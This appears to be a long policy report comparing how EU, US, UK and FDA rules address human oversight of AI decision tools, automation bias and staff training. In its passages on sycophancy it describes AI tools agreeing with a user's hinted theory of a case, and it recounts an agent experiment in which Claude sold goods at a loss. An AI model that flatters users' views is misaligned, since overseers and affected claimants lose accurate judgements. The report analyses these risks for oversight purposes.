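Courts often have to establish a person's state of mind, such as intent, but automation bias is harder to prove from a single wrong decision. A caseworker who approved a tool's mistake may have read the whole file and made the same mistake. Psychologists usually demonstrate a bias by observing many decisions under experimental conditions, and Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting an office's work this way would probably cost too much. A standard test might one day be cheaper, but courts might give it little weight. Researchers still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, the best-known test of unconscious prejudice, predicts behaviour, and a similar test for automation bias might face the same doubts.

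Laux and Ruschemeier regard expert testimony as the only viable route for now. An expert could examine what the provider and the office told overseers about the bias, and check the time stamps on the overseers' decisions. If a caseworker repeatedly approved thirty-page files within eleven seconds of opening them, the office would struggle to argue that she had overseen those decisions. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but a claimant's appeal may well take longer.

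The number of overrides alone doesn't show how well people catch a tool's errors. Suppose that caseworkers overrode 4 of the tool's last 1,000 recommendations. If those four were the only wrong ones, the caseworkers caught every error. If the tool was wrong 60 times, they missed at least 56 errors. An inspector can't distinguish these cases without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the provider of a hiring tool sets its own fairness threshold, requiring every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who approves the list may be deferring to the tool, or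 may reasonably have concluded that the numbers are too small to be meaningful.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that an authority cannot directly observe whether overseers can catch errors, and that this ability fades when the system works well. The authority can see that the employer assigned someone and provided training, but Bauer calls such procedure "a poor proxy". Bauer runs a compliance firm and proposes a contractual solution, in which providers promise to pay if human oversight fails, so the diagnosis also serves Bauer's commercial interest. The diagnosis is still consistent with what Laux and Ruschemeier say about proof.

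Divided supervision adds a practical difficulty. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, while national authorities still supervise the organizations that use them. If a large AI developer sold the benefits tool directly, the AI Office would judge whether the screen helped caseworkers stay alert, and a national authority would judge whether the benefits office had trained them. After a wrongful refusal, the developer could blame the caseworkers' workload while the benefits office blamed the screen.

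### What a defender could reply

The provider designs the interface once for every office that buys the tool, and its tests should reveal which errors the tool tends to make. A training department has neither advantage. Where the provider can't act itself, it can specify measures in the instructions, which the deployer must follow. On this view, the Act assigns the duty first to the party that knows the system best, then to the deployer. This argument is sound as a reading of the text, but it relies on providers to impose inconvenient requirements on their customers.

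A defender could also say that the critics overstate how hard it is to prove a violation. Article 14 regulates a product, so an authority need not show that a particular caseworker was biased. An inspector can check, before anyone is harmed, whether anything on the screen or in the manual would keep a user alert. If the clause requires only a warning, the inspector can easily prove that one is missing, but if the warning has to work, the inspector would also need to know how people behave when they see it.

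Laux and Ruschemeier themselves consider a defence of the vagueness. The wording may be weak because research on automation bias in people's work with AI is still developing. If lawmakers had prescribed a two-hour course in 2024, they might have fixed the wrong remedy in law for a decade. Standards bodies and courts can at least interpret "aware" as the evidence improves.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the focus on one bias could be a deliberate choice to tolerate human error as long as the power to decide does not shift to machines. This reasoning has some merit, because a tool that misreads one kind of bank statement will misread it in every office, and caseworkers who follow it will all wrong the same kind of claimant. But someone who loses income support because a caseworker distrusted a correct recommendation is harmed just as much as if the tool had made the error.

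Laux and Ruschemeier want standards on human oversight to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including all relevant biases. A standard could include a checklist that psychologists have verified. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be ideal, but they doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost. They suggested standards partly because they thought lawmakers were unlikely to amend the Act soon. Lawmakers did amend it a year later, but left Articles 13, 14 and 26 unchanged.

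### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the uses the Act lists, and a year later to AI in regulated products. The July 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex postponed them because the standards, the guidance and the national authorities were late.

| System | When Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
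| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| A system already in use or on the market before its date | Only once its design changes significantly |
| Such an older system, if intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The benefits office already has its tool, so the rules may not apply to its caseworkers until August 2030. They might never apply to a private employer that installs a hiring tool before December 2027 if the design stays the same. The exception covers a system's type and model, so a provider can keep selling new copies of an old design. It is unclear how the exception applies to a tool whose supplier replaces the underlying language model twice a year. A new model could well count as a significant change, and the exception would then soon lapse for most such tools.

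The Commission may limit the Act's requirements for AI in regulated products where other EU law offers equivalent protection, and it must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. It can limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, but not Article 26. Lawmakers also moved machinery out of this part of the Act, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the separate machinery rules.

Tools that fall under a listed use but pose no significant risk are also exempt, and the provider itself assesses whether its tool qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the exemption can cover a tool meant only to support a person's judgement, although automation bias may lead that person to follow the tool anyway. They suggest that providers should have to check their safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exemption. The 2026 amendment did not add this condition. It simplified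 the public registration of exempt systems, but providers must still document their assessment, and authorities can ask to see it. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which would probably rule it out for many benefits tools.

### The draft standard and the Commission's guidelines

Harmonised standards are technical documents that help providers comply with EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a provider that follows it can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and opened it to public comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). ISS, the Serbian standards body, lists an earlier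 draft that covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. Comments on that draft closed in November 2024.

According to DIN's project description, the standard will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector. The description doesn't mention training or automation bias. The standard is primarily for organizations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so its main audience is the software company. It could cover how to design a screen that keeps caseworkers alert, or which training to recommend in the manual. It is less suited to specifying how many hours of practice a benefits office's staff need.

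The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, more than three months late, cover only which systems count as high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) reported in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on the duties themselves would follow. Consultation on the draft ended on 23 June. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, it was not clear in May when the Commission would adopt a final version.

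Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an organization cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having a person approve the output, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that a human reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose or the area in which it is used, and that the rules require oversight for systems that are already high-risk.

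The July amendment made guidance on training more likely by adding Article 26, which requires trained overseers, to the articles whose application the Commission's guidelines must explain. The Commission must pay particular attention to the needs of smaller firms and local public authorities, which would include many benefits offices. The amendment sets no deadline for this part of the guidance, although a recital says that support should be in place in time for the rules to work.

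These rules may produce more paperwork than skill. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) broke Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and had four raters classify them. Only a minority directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, and most concerned processes or documents. The raters were AI engineers and researchers, not lawyers, and the study did not cover Article 26. Still, a company that has to prove compliance with dozens of documentation requirements may treat automation bias as just another item to document.

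### Data protection law's test of human involvement

Data protection law already addresses cases where a caseworker approves whatever a tool recommends. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The main question under the GDPR is how far the system in fact determined the decision, while under the AI Act it will be whether a person could have overridden the system.

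The EU's Court of Justice took a strict view in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, a score can count as an automated decision if the later loan decision is decisively based on it, even when a bank employee can decide otherwise. They conclude that an office could satisfy the AI Act's Articles 14 and 26, with overseers who understand automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

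In a 2021 opinion, EU data protection authorities were more hopeful, saying that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. The two positions are compatible, because oversight that is qualified on paper can be absent in practice. A caseworker makes a decision if she reads the file and reaches her own conclusion, even if the tool agrees with her a hundred times in a row, but not if she reads only the tool's recommendation. She may have attended the same course in either case. The European Data Protection Supervisor's test requires a person's involvement to improve the quality of decisions, which distinguishes the two cases more clearly than an attendance record does.

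In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organizations planning oversight under the AI Act can draw on the GDPR. The AI Act's clause on automation bias is directed at the provider, while under the GDPR the office is responsible because it processes the claimant's data. The office therefore has a reason to train its caseworkers now, before the high-risk rules apply.

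Article 22 allows fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's consent, or authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. A country could therefore authorise automated benefits decisions by statute. Article 22 doesn't require any training. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human actually made a decision.

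### AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, whereas the overseer discussed so far had one recommendation to accept or reject. An agent in the benefits office might request missing payslips, update the claimant's record, calculate her income and draft the refusal letter, and the caseworker might see only the letter.

Small error rates accumulate over such a sequence. If each of 50 steps independently had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about 61% (0.99^50). This is only an illustration, because real agents sometimes correct their own mistakes and many mistakes are harmless. But a caseworker who checks the letter against the agent's own income calculation will not notice that the agent filed the brother's loan as wages at step three.

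Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act relies on assumptions that fit agents poorly: that a system has clear boundaries when someone starts using it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides clearly between provider and deployer. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and offered to deliver products in person. It lost money through a series of choices, and an overseer could not have prevented the loss by reversing any single output. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

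Parts of Article 14 fit agents reasonably well. Oversight must be commensurate with the system's autonomy, and overseers must be able to monitor its operation and stop it. A provider could comply by making the agent pause for approval before it changes a record or sends a letter. The clause on automation bias fits less well because it concerns reliance on "the output". With an agent, the more likely failure is that the caseworker never looks at the step that went wrong, because nothing drew her attention to it. Training would have to teach her which steps to inspect, but Article 14 contains no guidance on choosing them.

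The high-risk rules may not cover a given agent. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. According to SRD's summary of the draft guidelines, a general-purpose system can count as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Data Protection Report appears to treat an organization that creates an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, as a provider. On that reading, an HR department that built such an agent from an off-the-shelf model would have to enable its own recruiters to remain aware of automation bias.

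The July amendment gives such a department some help. When an organization becomes the provider of a high-risk system by changing someone else's, the original provider must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes". Neither the general literacy duty nor Article 26 contains those words. The original provider can avoid this obligation by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

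## US federal guidance

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's general AI literacy duty. Federal rules on AI training bind federal agencies, while guidance for private employers is voluntary. If a federal agency and an insurance company used the same tool to process claims, only the agency would have a federal duty to train the staff who operate it.

### The training clause for federal agencies

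The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies run their programmes, issued its current AI instructions on 3 April 2025. These instructions, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, safety, or access to jobs, credit and government services.

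One of the minimum practices requires agencies to ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" for the people who operate the AI, so that they can interpret its output, act on it and manage the associated risks. The training should fit the system and how the agency uses it. Each agency decides how often to repeat it.

If the benefits office were part of a US federal agency, its tool would probably count as high-impact, because OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for deciding claims to critical federal benefits. The caseworkers would then need training on that tool. OMB's clause is firmer on this point than Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which only requires the office to take the context of use into account. OMB's clause also requires "assessment", and its heading, "Ensure Adequate Human Training and Assessment", suggests that the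 agency has to assess the operators themselves.

OMB does not explain what the assessment should measure, and the clause does not mention any failure modes. An agency could ask ten multiple-choice questions about the tool's menus and the privacy rules. A caseworker with a perfect score might still accept a second job that the tool made up, or prompt the tool into treating a loan as income.

Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB lists sources of risk, including outputs that are "inaccurate or misleading" and the use of AI for tasks to which it is poorly suited. OMB counts these risks even if the people making a decision don't know how much the AI influenced it, which comes close to describing automation bias. A conscientious agency could build a good course from this list, but others could overlook it because the training clause does not refer to it.

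The memorandum covers executive agencies, including independent regulators, but not AI in national security systems. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow its minimum practices. The memorandum also does not cover states, so it does not protect people whose unemployment appeals Nevada decides with the help of AI. OMB notes that it creates no rights for the public, so a federal claimant has no right under it to a trained caseworker.

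The instructions are much looser for AI that is not high-impact. The larger agencies had to publish AI strategies that include plans to "achieve AI literacy for non-practitioners involved in AI", but OMB does not define AI literacy. Federal employees in general are responsible for developing "foundational knowledge of how to use AI responsibly". OMB justifies training them by saying that it improves efficiency and increases AI adoption.

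### What OMB removed in 2025

The previous memorandum, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024), required agencies to train and assess operators to "combat any human-machine teaming issues (such as automation bias)". OMB deleted this phrase from the 2025 version, which does not mention automation bias at all. The 2025 version also requires periodic training, which the 2024 version only recommended.

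OMB's 2025 guidance dropped two related requirements from 2024. The first was that each agency's impact assessment consider the possible failure modes of the AI and of the broader system, including those that human users cause. The 2025 list of contents for an impact assessment has no such item. The second was that agencies update or repeat practices such as training when a significant change to the AI made them less effective. In 2025, OMB still recognised that a change can make earlier training misleading, but it explicitly required agencies to reassess the system's impact and did not mention retraining operators. Retraining matters for a tool built on a language model because the next model may agree with caseworkers more readily than the one they learned on.

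| Text | Names automation bias | Requires assessment of the people who use the system |
|---|---|---|
| M-24-10, March 2024 to April 2025 | Yes, operators must be able to combat it | Yes |
| M-25-21, since April 2025 | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 | Yes, overseers must be able to remain aware of it | No |

The 2024 clause combined the assessment requirement found in the current US memorandum with the reference to automation bias found in the EU's Article 14. An inspector could have asked an agency how it assessed its operators' ability to combat automation bias, and a privacy quiz would have been weak evidence. Under the current memorandum, an inspector can ask for an assessment but has little ground to object if it didn't cover automation bias. Under Article 14, an inspector will be able to ask what the provider did about the bias, but not to demand anyone's test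 results.

No one can tell how well the combination would have worked, because OMB replaced the memorandum about four months after the 1 December 2024 compliance deadline. The 2024 text did not specify a test either, so agencies might have assessed awareness of automation bias with the same kind of quiz.

The deletion may have mattered less than it seems. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, points out in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that the 2025 memorandum kept much of the earlier practices. "Manage associated risks" is broad enough to include automation bias, and OMB wanted to keep requirements to a minimum. An agency that already taught the subject had no reason to stop. But an official who had never heard of automation bias could have learned from the old clause, and not from the new one, that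 a course should cover it.

### How human review takes AI out of the rules

The training clause applies only to high-impact AI, so the definition of "high-impact" determines which operators must be trained. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, interpreted the definition in August 2026. In *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM complained that hiring a federal employee takes 87 days on average and that other agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard.

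OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memorandum to agency heads, covers uses such as screening résumés, summarising candidates and recommending which applicants to reject. OMB presumes that AI used as a principal basis for hiring decisions is high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing. In OPM's view, AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The official's own review then justifies the decision, and the minimum practices, including training, no longer apply.

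This reasoning is circular. The training would be meant to enable officials to review AI output independently, yet an agency can avoid the duty to train them by determining that they already do so. An official with strong automation bias may believe she reviewed the file independently. If her agency believes it too, she gets no training under the clause, although she needs it most.

OPM anticipates part of this problem. Its test is "functional, not formal", so a signature is not enough. The agency must treat a use as high-impact if officials in practice approve the AI's output without looking at the underlying record, or if their reasons for rejecting a candidate merely restate the AI's reasons without independent verification. An auditor could look for restated reasons by comparing the official's text with the AI's, so this is one of the more usable signs of automation bias in the federal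 documents. The comparison would not catch an official who copied the AI's conclusion but worded the reasons differently.

OPM's conditions also don't specify a reading order. The official must consider the entire application as well as the AI's summary, but may read the summary first. After reading in the summary that a candidate lacks the required experience, she may look for confirmation of this in his own documents.

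Independent review is also in tension with the speed OPM wants. Suppose an official has 300 applications. Reading them at 12 minutes each takes 60 hours, while reading only AI summaries at three minutes each takes 15. The 45 hours saved are the independent review on which the exemption depends. Good references to the source documents could speed up honest checking as well, and much of the 87 days probably consists of waiting rather than reading. But an agency that reports large savings in reading time should have to explain where they came from.

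Even when hiring AI is not high-impact, agencies must still check, among other things, whether it applies veterans' preference correctly, is accessible to people with disabilities and protects applicants' data. They do not have to check whether reviewers notice the AI's mistakes. OPM requires sampling and quality assurance for some uses, but only to establish the AI's accuracy. A tool could pass with 97% accuracy while the officials who use it accept all of its errors. Agencies that adopt OPM's optional model text promise to revisit a determination if tests or audits show that the review controls are not working. An agency would need something like a seeded-error test to find that out, and OPM does not require one.

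In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but objected to the memo's treatment of AI that assesses individual applicants, because a summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job even if a person makes the final decision. Many agencies had already used logic similar to the memo's to conclude that tools that do not make decisions directly are not high-impact. OPM stresses that its assessments are its own views, developed in consultation with OMB, and that agencies remain responsible for their own assessments.

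### Pilots, waivers and the April 2026 deadline

OMB's 2025 memorandum exempts some high-impact AI pilot programmes from its minimum practices, including training, if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable, and people who may interact with the AI should be able to opt out where possible. OMB does not specify how long or how large a pilot may be. In a six-month pilot, caseworkers could use the tool to decide real claims before anyone had trained them on it, when they knew least about its mistakes.

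A chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. An agency short of trainers might claim an impediment, but it would have to defend that claim in public. According to the National Law Review, the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

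Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices. They were supposed to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs reported compliance and filled in nine fields on risk management for each of its 90 high-impact uses in operation. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them.
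- The Department of Labor also reported compliance. It listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.
- NASA reported that its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its inventory showed that an independent review was not finished.
- The Department of Energy reclassified two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact.
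- The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system, and its remaining high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.
- The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventory and did not respond to FedScoop.

Reclassification may be correct, since an assistant that drafts emails in a laboratory probably isn't a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But reclassification also removes the training requirement, and it costs less than complying. Waivers were rare, perhaps because reclassification made them unnecessary. The Department of Energy issued one of the few, waiving independent review for a document search tool it had already classified as not high-impact.

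A completed inventory can show that an agency reports having trained its operators, but not whether they practised on faulty output or watched a video. Agencies' compliance plans give no more detail about the content of training. OPM's plan, for instance, has separate headings for high-impact determinations and waivers but not for operator training, which would fall under the general implementation of risk practices. In 2025, FedScoop found that agencies differed in how elaborately they identified high-impact AI and how closely they followed the risk practices.

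In its October 2026 report *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office responsible for AI at the Department of Defense had problems with collaboration and its workforce. GAO recommended that it address the staffing needs of its responsible AI work. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and its January 2026 strategy prioritized speed. GAO's finding concerns the people who run the responsible AI programme, so it is only indirect evidence about those who operate the systems. However, a programme that lacks staff is less likely to check what thousands of operators have learned.

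M-25-21 was still in force in August 2026, when OPM treated it as controlling. OMB's list of memoranda up to 24 June 2026 contains no replacement. It does include *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which OMB issued in December 2025 alongside the existing instructions.

### The AI Training Act

Congress had already legislated on the content of federal AI training before either memorandum. The *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), or AI Training Act, requires OMB to provide a programme at least once a year. It must cover:

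- the science behind AI and how it works
- introductory concepts about the technology
- how AI can benefit the government
- its risks, including discrimination and risks to privacy
- ways to reduce those risks, including how to create and identify reliable, safe and trustworthy AI
- future trends

The Act is more specific about content than M-25-21, but the only risks it names are discrimination and privacy. A caseworker trained in these could notice that a tool refuses one group of claimants more often than another, but she might not learn that the tool may invent a payslip or agree with her suspicions. Hallucination would fit naturally under "reliable" AI, if the course designer thinks to include it.

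The programme is mainly for people who buy, build, test and manage systems. Teaching them about failure modes could help before a tool reaches caseworkers, because they can ask a supplier how often its model makes things up. An agency head may add other employees, but the Act does not require agencies to include people who only use AI to decide cases. It excludes the Department of Defense and the National Nuclear Security Administration.

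Congress asked for ways to measure participation and collect feedback, so an agency could report high attendance and satisfaction among its contracting staff without testing any of them. OMB must update the programme at least every two years, which is useful because the field changes quickly. The Act expires in October 2032.

### Advice for private employers

The US Department of Labor issued its voluntary AI Literacy Framework in February 2026 "as a resource for program design". The accompanying notice is addressed to state workforce agencies, community colleges, apprenticeship agencies and similar bodies. It does not list private employers, but the framework has a section of advice for them.

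The framework covers five content areas: understanding the principles of AI, exploring its uses, directing it effectively, evaluating its outputs and using it responsibly. In the first area, under "Hallucinations and accuracy limits", the Department of Labor warns that AI can be confident but wrong and says workers should verify results and "avoid overreliance". The fourth area describes how to verify them: check claims against trusted sources, look for missing steps or faulty assumptions, and apply one's own expertise. A worker who followed this advice would catch many hallucinations. For teaching about hallucinations, the voluntary framework is more useful to a course designer than the binding memorandum for federal agencies.

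The content areas do not mention automation bias or sycophancy. Omitting automation bias is the smaller gap, because the warning against overreliance partly covers it. However, the guidance advises workers to be careful without explaining why careful people stop checking after a long run of correct answers.

Sycophancy is a bigger gap because some of the framework's advice could make it worse. Under "directing AI effectively", workers learn to give the AI context and specific goals, and to keep refining the output until it meets the desired standard. That is sound advice for a marketing text, but a caseworker could follow it by giving the tool her theory of the case as context and rephrasing the question until the answer fits. The advice on evaluation offers limited protection, since one of its criteria is whether an output achieves the desired goal and supports the right message, and a sycophantic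 answer would do well on both.

A small addition to the framework could cover sycophancy. The framework already covers how word choice affects output, though in the context of ambiguity, and it recommends learning by doing, including practice with badly written prompts. In an exercise of about ten minutes, a trainer could have workers ask about the same file twice, once neutrally and once with a hint, and compare the answers. The Department says it will update the framework regularly, and state attorneys general have already raised sycophancy with AI developers.

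The Department of Labor encourages training providers to evaluate whether participants gain practical, transferable skills, but it sets no test or pass mark. That is understandable, since its framework is for everyone from apprentices to office managers. For staff who decide claims or screen applicants, the department acknowledges in the framework that employers may need to define a deeper level of skill.

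### NIST's treatment of automation bias

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, offers voluntary guidance to companies and agencies. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing includes training staff in AI risk management as their duties require. Mapping includes defining, assessing and documenting how an organization makes sure that operators are proficient with a system, so NIST, like OMB, wants organizations to assess operators.

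NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, applies the framework to models that produce text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks, including confabulation (NIST's term for hallucination) and "human-AI configuration", which concerns how people and AI systems are combined and interact. The latter includes automation bias, over-reliance, unjustified aversion to algorithms and people's tendency to treat AI as human.

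This heading is more useful in practice than a list of technical defects. If automation bias arises from the combination of person and system, an organization has to look at both, including the screen, the workload and the training. Listing aversion alongside automation bias also discourages courses that only frighten people. An employer could build most of a syllabus on failure modes from NIST's two risks and the Department of Labor's exercises, but would have to add the lesson on leading questions.

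In 2024, OMB encouraged agencies to take further practices from NIST's framework. The corresponding passage of the 2025 memorandum no longer mentions it.

### Medical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses automation bias for a different purpose, to help decide which software it regulates. Under a 2016 law, some clinical decision support software, which gives doctors information or recommendations about patients, is not a medical device, so the FDA does not regulate it. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, sets out the four conditions that such software must meet. The last is that the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations.

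In its 2022 guidance, the FDA considered automation bias more likely when software offers one answer instead of a list of options, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. Software that gave a single recommendation was therefore subject to regulation. The FDA dropped this rule on 6 January 2026. According to Cooley, the agency is still concerned about automation bias but now addresses it under the condition on independent review. It also still treats software as a device if its recommendations require an immediate response, for example within 24 hours. The law firm AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA considers over-reliance a particular danger when decisions are urgent.

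The FDA reissued the document on 29 January 2026 as *Clinical Decision Support Software*, and its website still listed that version as final in September. Its recommendations are nonbinding, but a software company that ignores them risks having to defend its product against a claim that it is an unapproved device.

Cooley calls the FDA's reliance on automation bias controversial, partly because doctors make urgent decisions all the time and because the FDA cites only one article to support its concern, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute. The complaint about the citation is fair, but newer medical evidence also supports the FDA's concern, such as the 2023 mammogram experiment with radiologists.

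The OPM memorandum does not account for time pressure. It assumes that an official who has the record can review it independently, while the FDA recognises that a doctor with only minutes to decide may be unable to do so, even if the software shows its reasoning. But the FDA responds by regulating the software. None of the four conditions depends on whether the doctor has been trained, so a hospital can buy a tool that meets them all and never teach its doctors about automation bias.

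## National frameworks outside the EU and the United States

The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Japan and South Korea have no equivalent of the EU's Article 4, which covers almost every organization that uses AI. Some governments outside the EU do impose requirements on their own departments. In Canada, for example, a binding directive requires federal institutions to train staff who work with automated decision systems. Velasco and colleagues' description of the EU as the only region with binding AI literacy duties of any kind is therefore roughly right only for private employers. British employers have a less direct reason to train staff, because the law may treat a machine's decision as unreviewed if the person who reviewed it had no suitable training.

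### When a British reviewer counts

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. Under the changes made by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains what "meaningful" requires in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026). The reviewer should:

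- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- be "suitably trained and qualified" to grasp how the system works and what it produces, as well as its "limitations, and risks"
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based

The ICO treats training as one of the conditions for a person's involvement in a decision to count, not as a separate requirement. An organization that neglects training risks having its decisions legally classed as solely automated. If the benefits office were in Leeds and had never trained its caseworkers on the tool, even a refusal signed by a caseworker could fall into that category. The office would then have to give the claimant information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention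 and contest the result.

A stricter rule applies if the decision relies even partly on "special category" data, which includes health information. If the claimant's file contains a doctor's letter, a solely automated decision based on that letter is lawful only with her explicit consent, or if a contract or law provides the basis and there is also a substantial public interest. A public benefits office could probably rely on a law, but a private insurer with untrained reviewers might have had no valid basis for thousands of past decisions.

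This gives organizations a practical reason to train reviewers, but they can also avoid the need to. In *Meaningful human involvement*, which deals with recruitment, the ICO accepts that employers may use such tools either to support decisions with "consistent meaningful human involvement" or to decide without it, as long as they apply the safeguards. An employer that finds training expensive can choose the second option and set up a complaints process instead. That may be more honest if the reviewers would have approved everything anyway. But applicants then have to notice errors themselves, and they know less about the tool than a trained reviewer would.

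The ICO says reviewers should apply the criteria to every decision they make about a person, before it takes effect. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's decisions unchecked. The organization should also record how the reviewer was involved.

An ICO recruitment example shows why consistency matters. A hiring manager carefully weighs one candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another with a click because an automated process gave a low score. Only the first candidate received a human decision, although the same manager, with the same training, handled both. The same could easily happen in the benefits office. A caseworker who reads every page of the borderline files but clicks through the "obvious" refusals would be competently overseeing only the borderline cases.

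The draft chapter refers only to "limitations, and risks" and doesn't name automation bias, hallucination or over-reliance. A training provider could cover that wording with a slide about inaccurate data. However, the last criterion addresses automation bias through the reviewer's behaviour, by requiring her to take the relevant data into account. A caseworker who signs a refusal without opening a relevant letter from the claimant's brother has not met it, however many courses she has attended. An authority could establish this from the record of which documents she opened, without proving her state of mind.

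The ICO's guidance was still a draft in August 2026. The ICO published it for consultation on 31 March 2026 and states in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), courts must take the finished code into account in relevant cases, and the ICO must have regard to it when enforcing the law. If the code keeps the criterion on training, a claimant's lawyer could use it in court.

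### Automation bias in the ICO's practical advice

The ICO is more specific in its practical advice. It was writing about automation bias by April 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes a post in which the ICO identified two risks to human review in complex systems. One was automation bias, in which people stop using their own judgement because they believe the system is based on maths and data. The other was "lack of interpretability", in which reviewers can't tell how the system reached its result.

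The post also advised that training should give reviewers a healthy scepticism towards the system and a sense of how often it could be wrong. The advice about error rates is unusual and useful, because a caseworker who knows only that the tool "can make mistakes" doesn't know how hard to look for them. If she knows that it gets about one recommendation in twenty wrong, and she has agreed with the last two hundred, she has reason to suspect that she missed around ten. Knowing the error rate also discourages needless distrust, since nineteen recommendations in twenty are right.

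ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for audits, makes the connection with the law explicit. The ICO attributes human review that isn't meaningful to the same two causes, automation bias and lack of interpretability, and warns that the result may breach the UK GDPR. It then lists ways in which an organization can meet its expectations. These include "adequate training" and appropriate qualifications for reviewers, but also several measures that training can't replace:

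- a manageable caseload, with enough time for each task
- independence and the ability to influence senior decisions
- a log of the decisions that reviewers override, with their reasons
- checks on outsourced reviews, to confirm that they happen at the right stage and as directed

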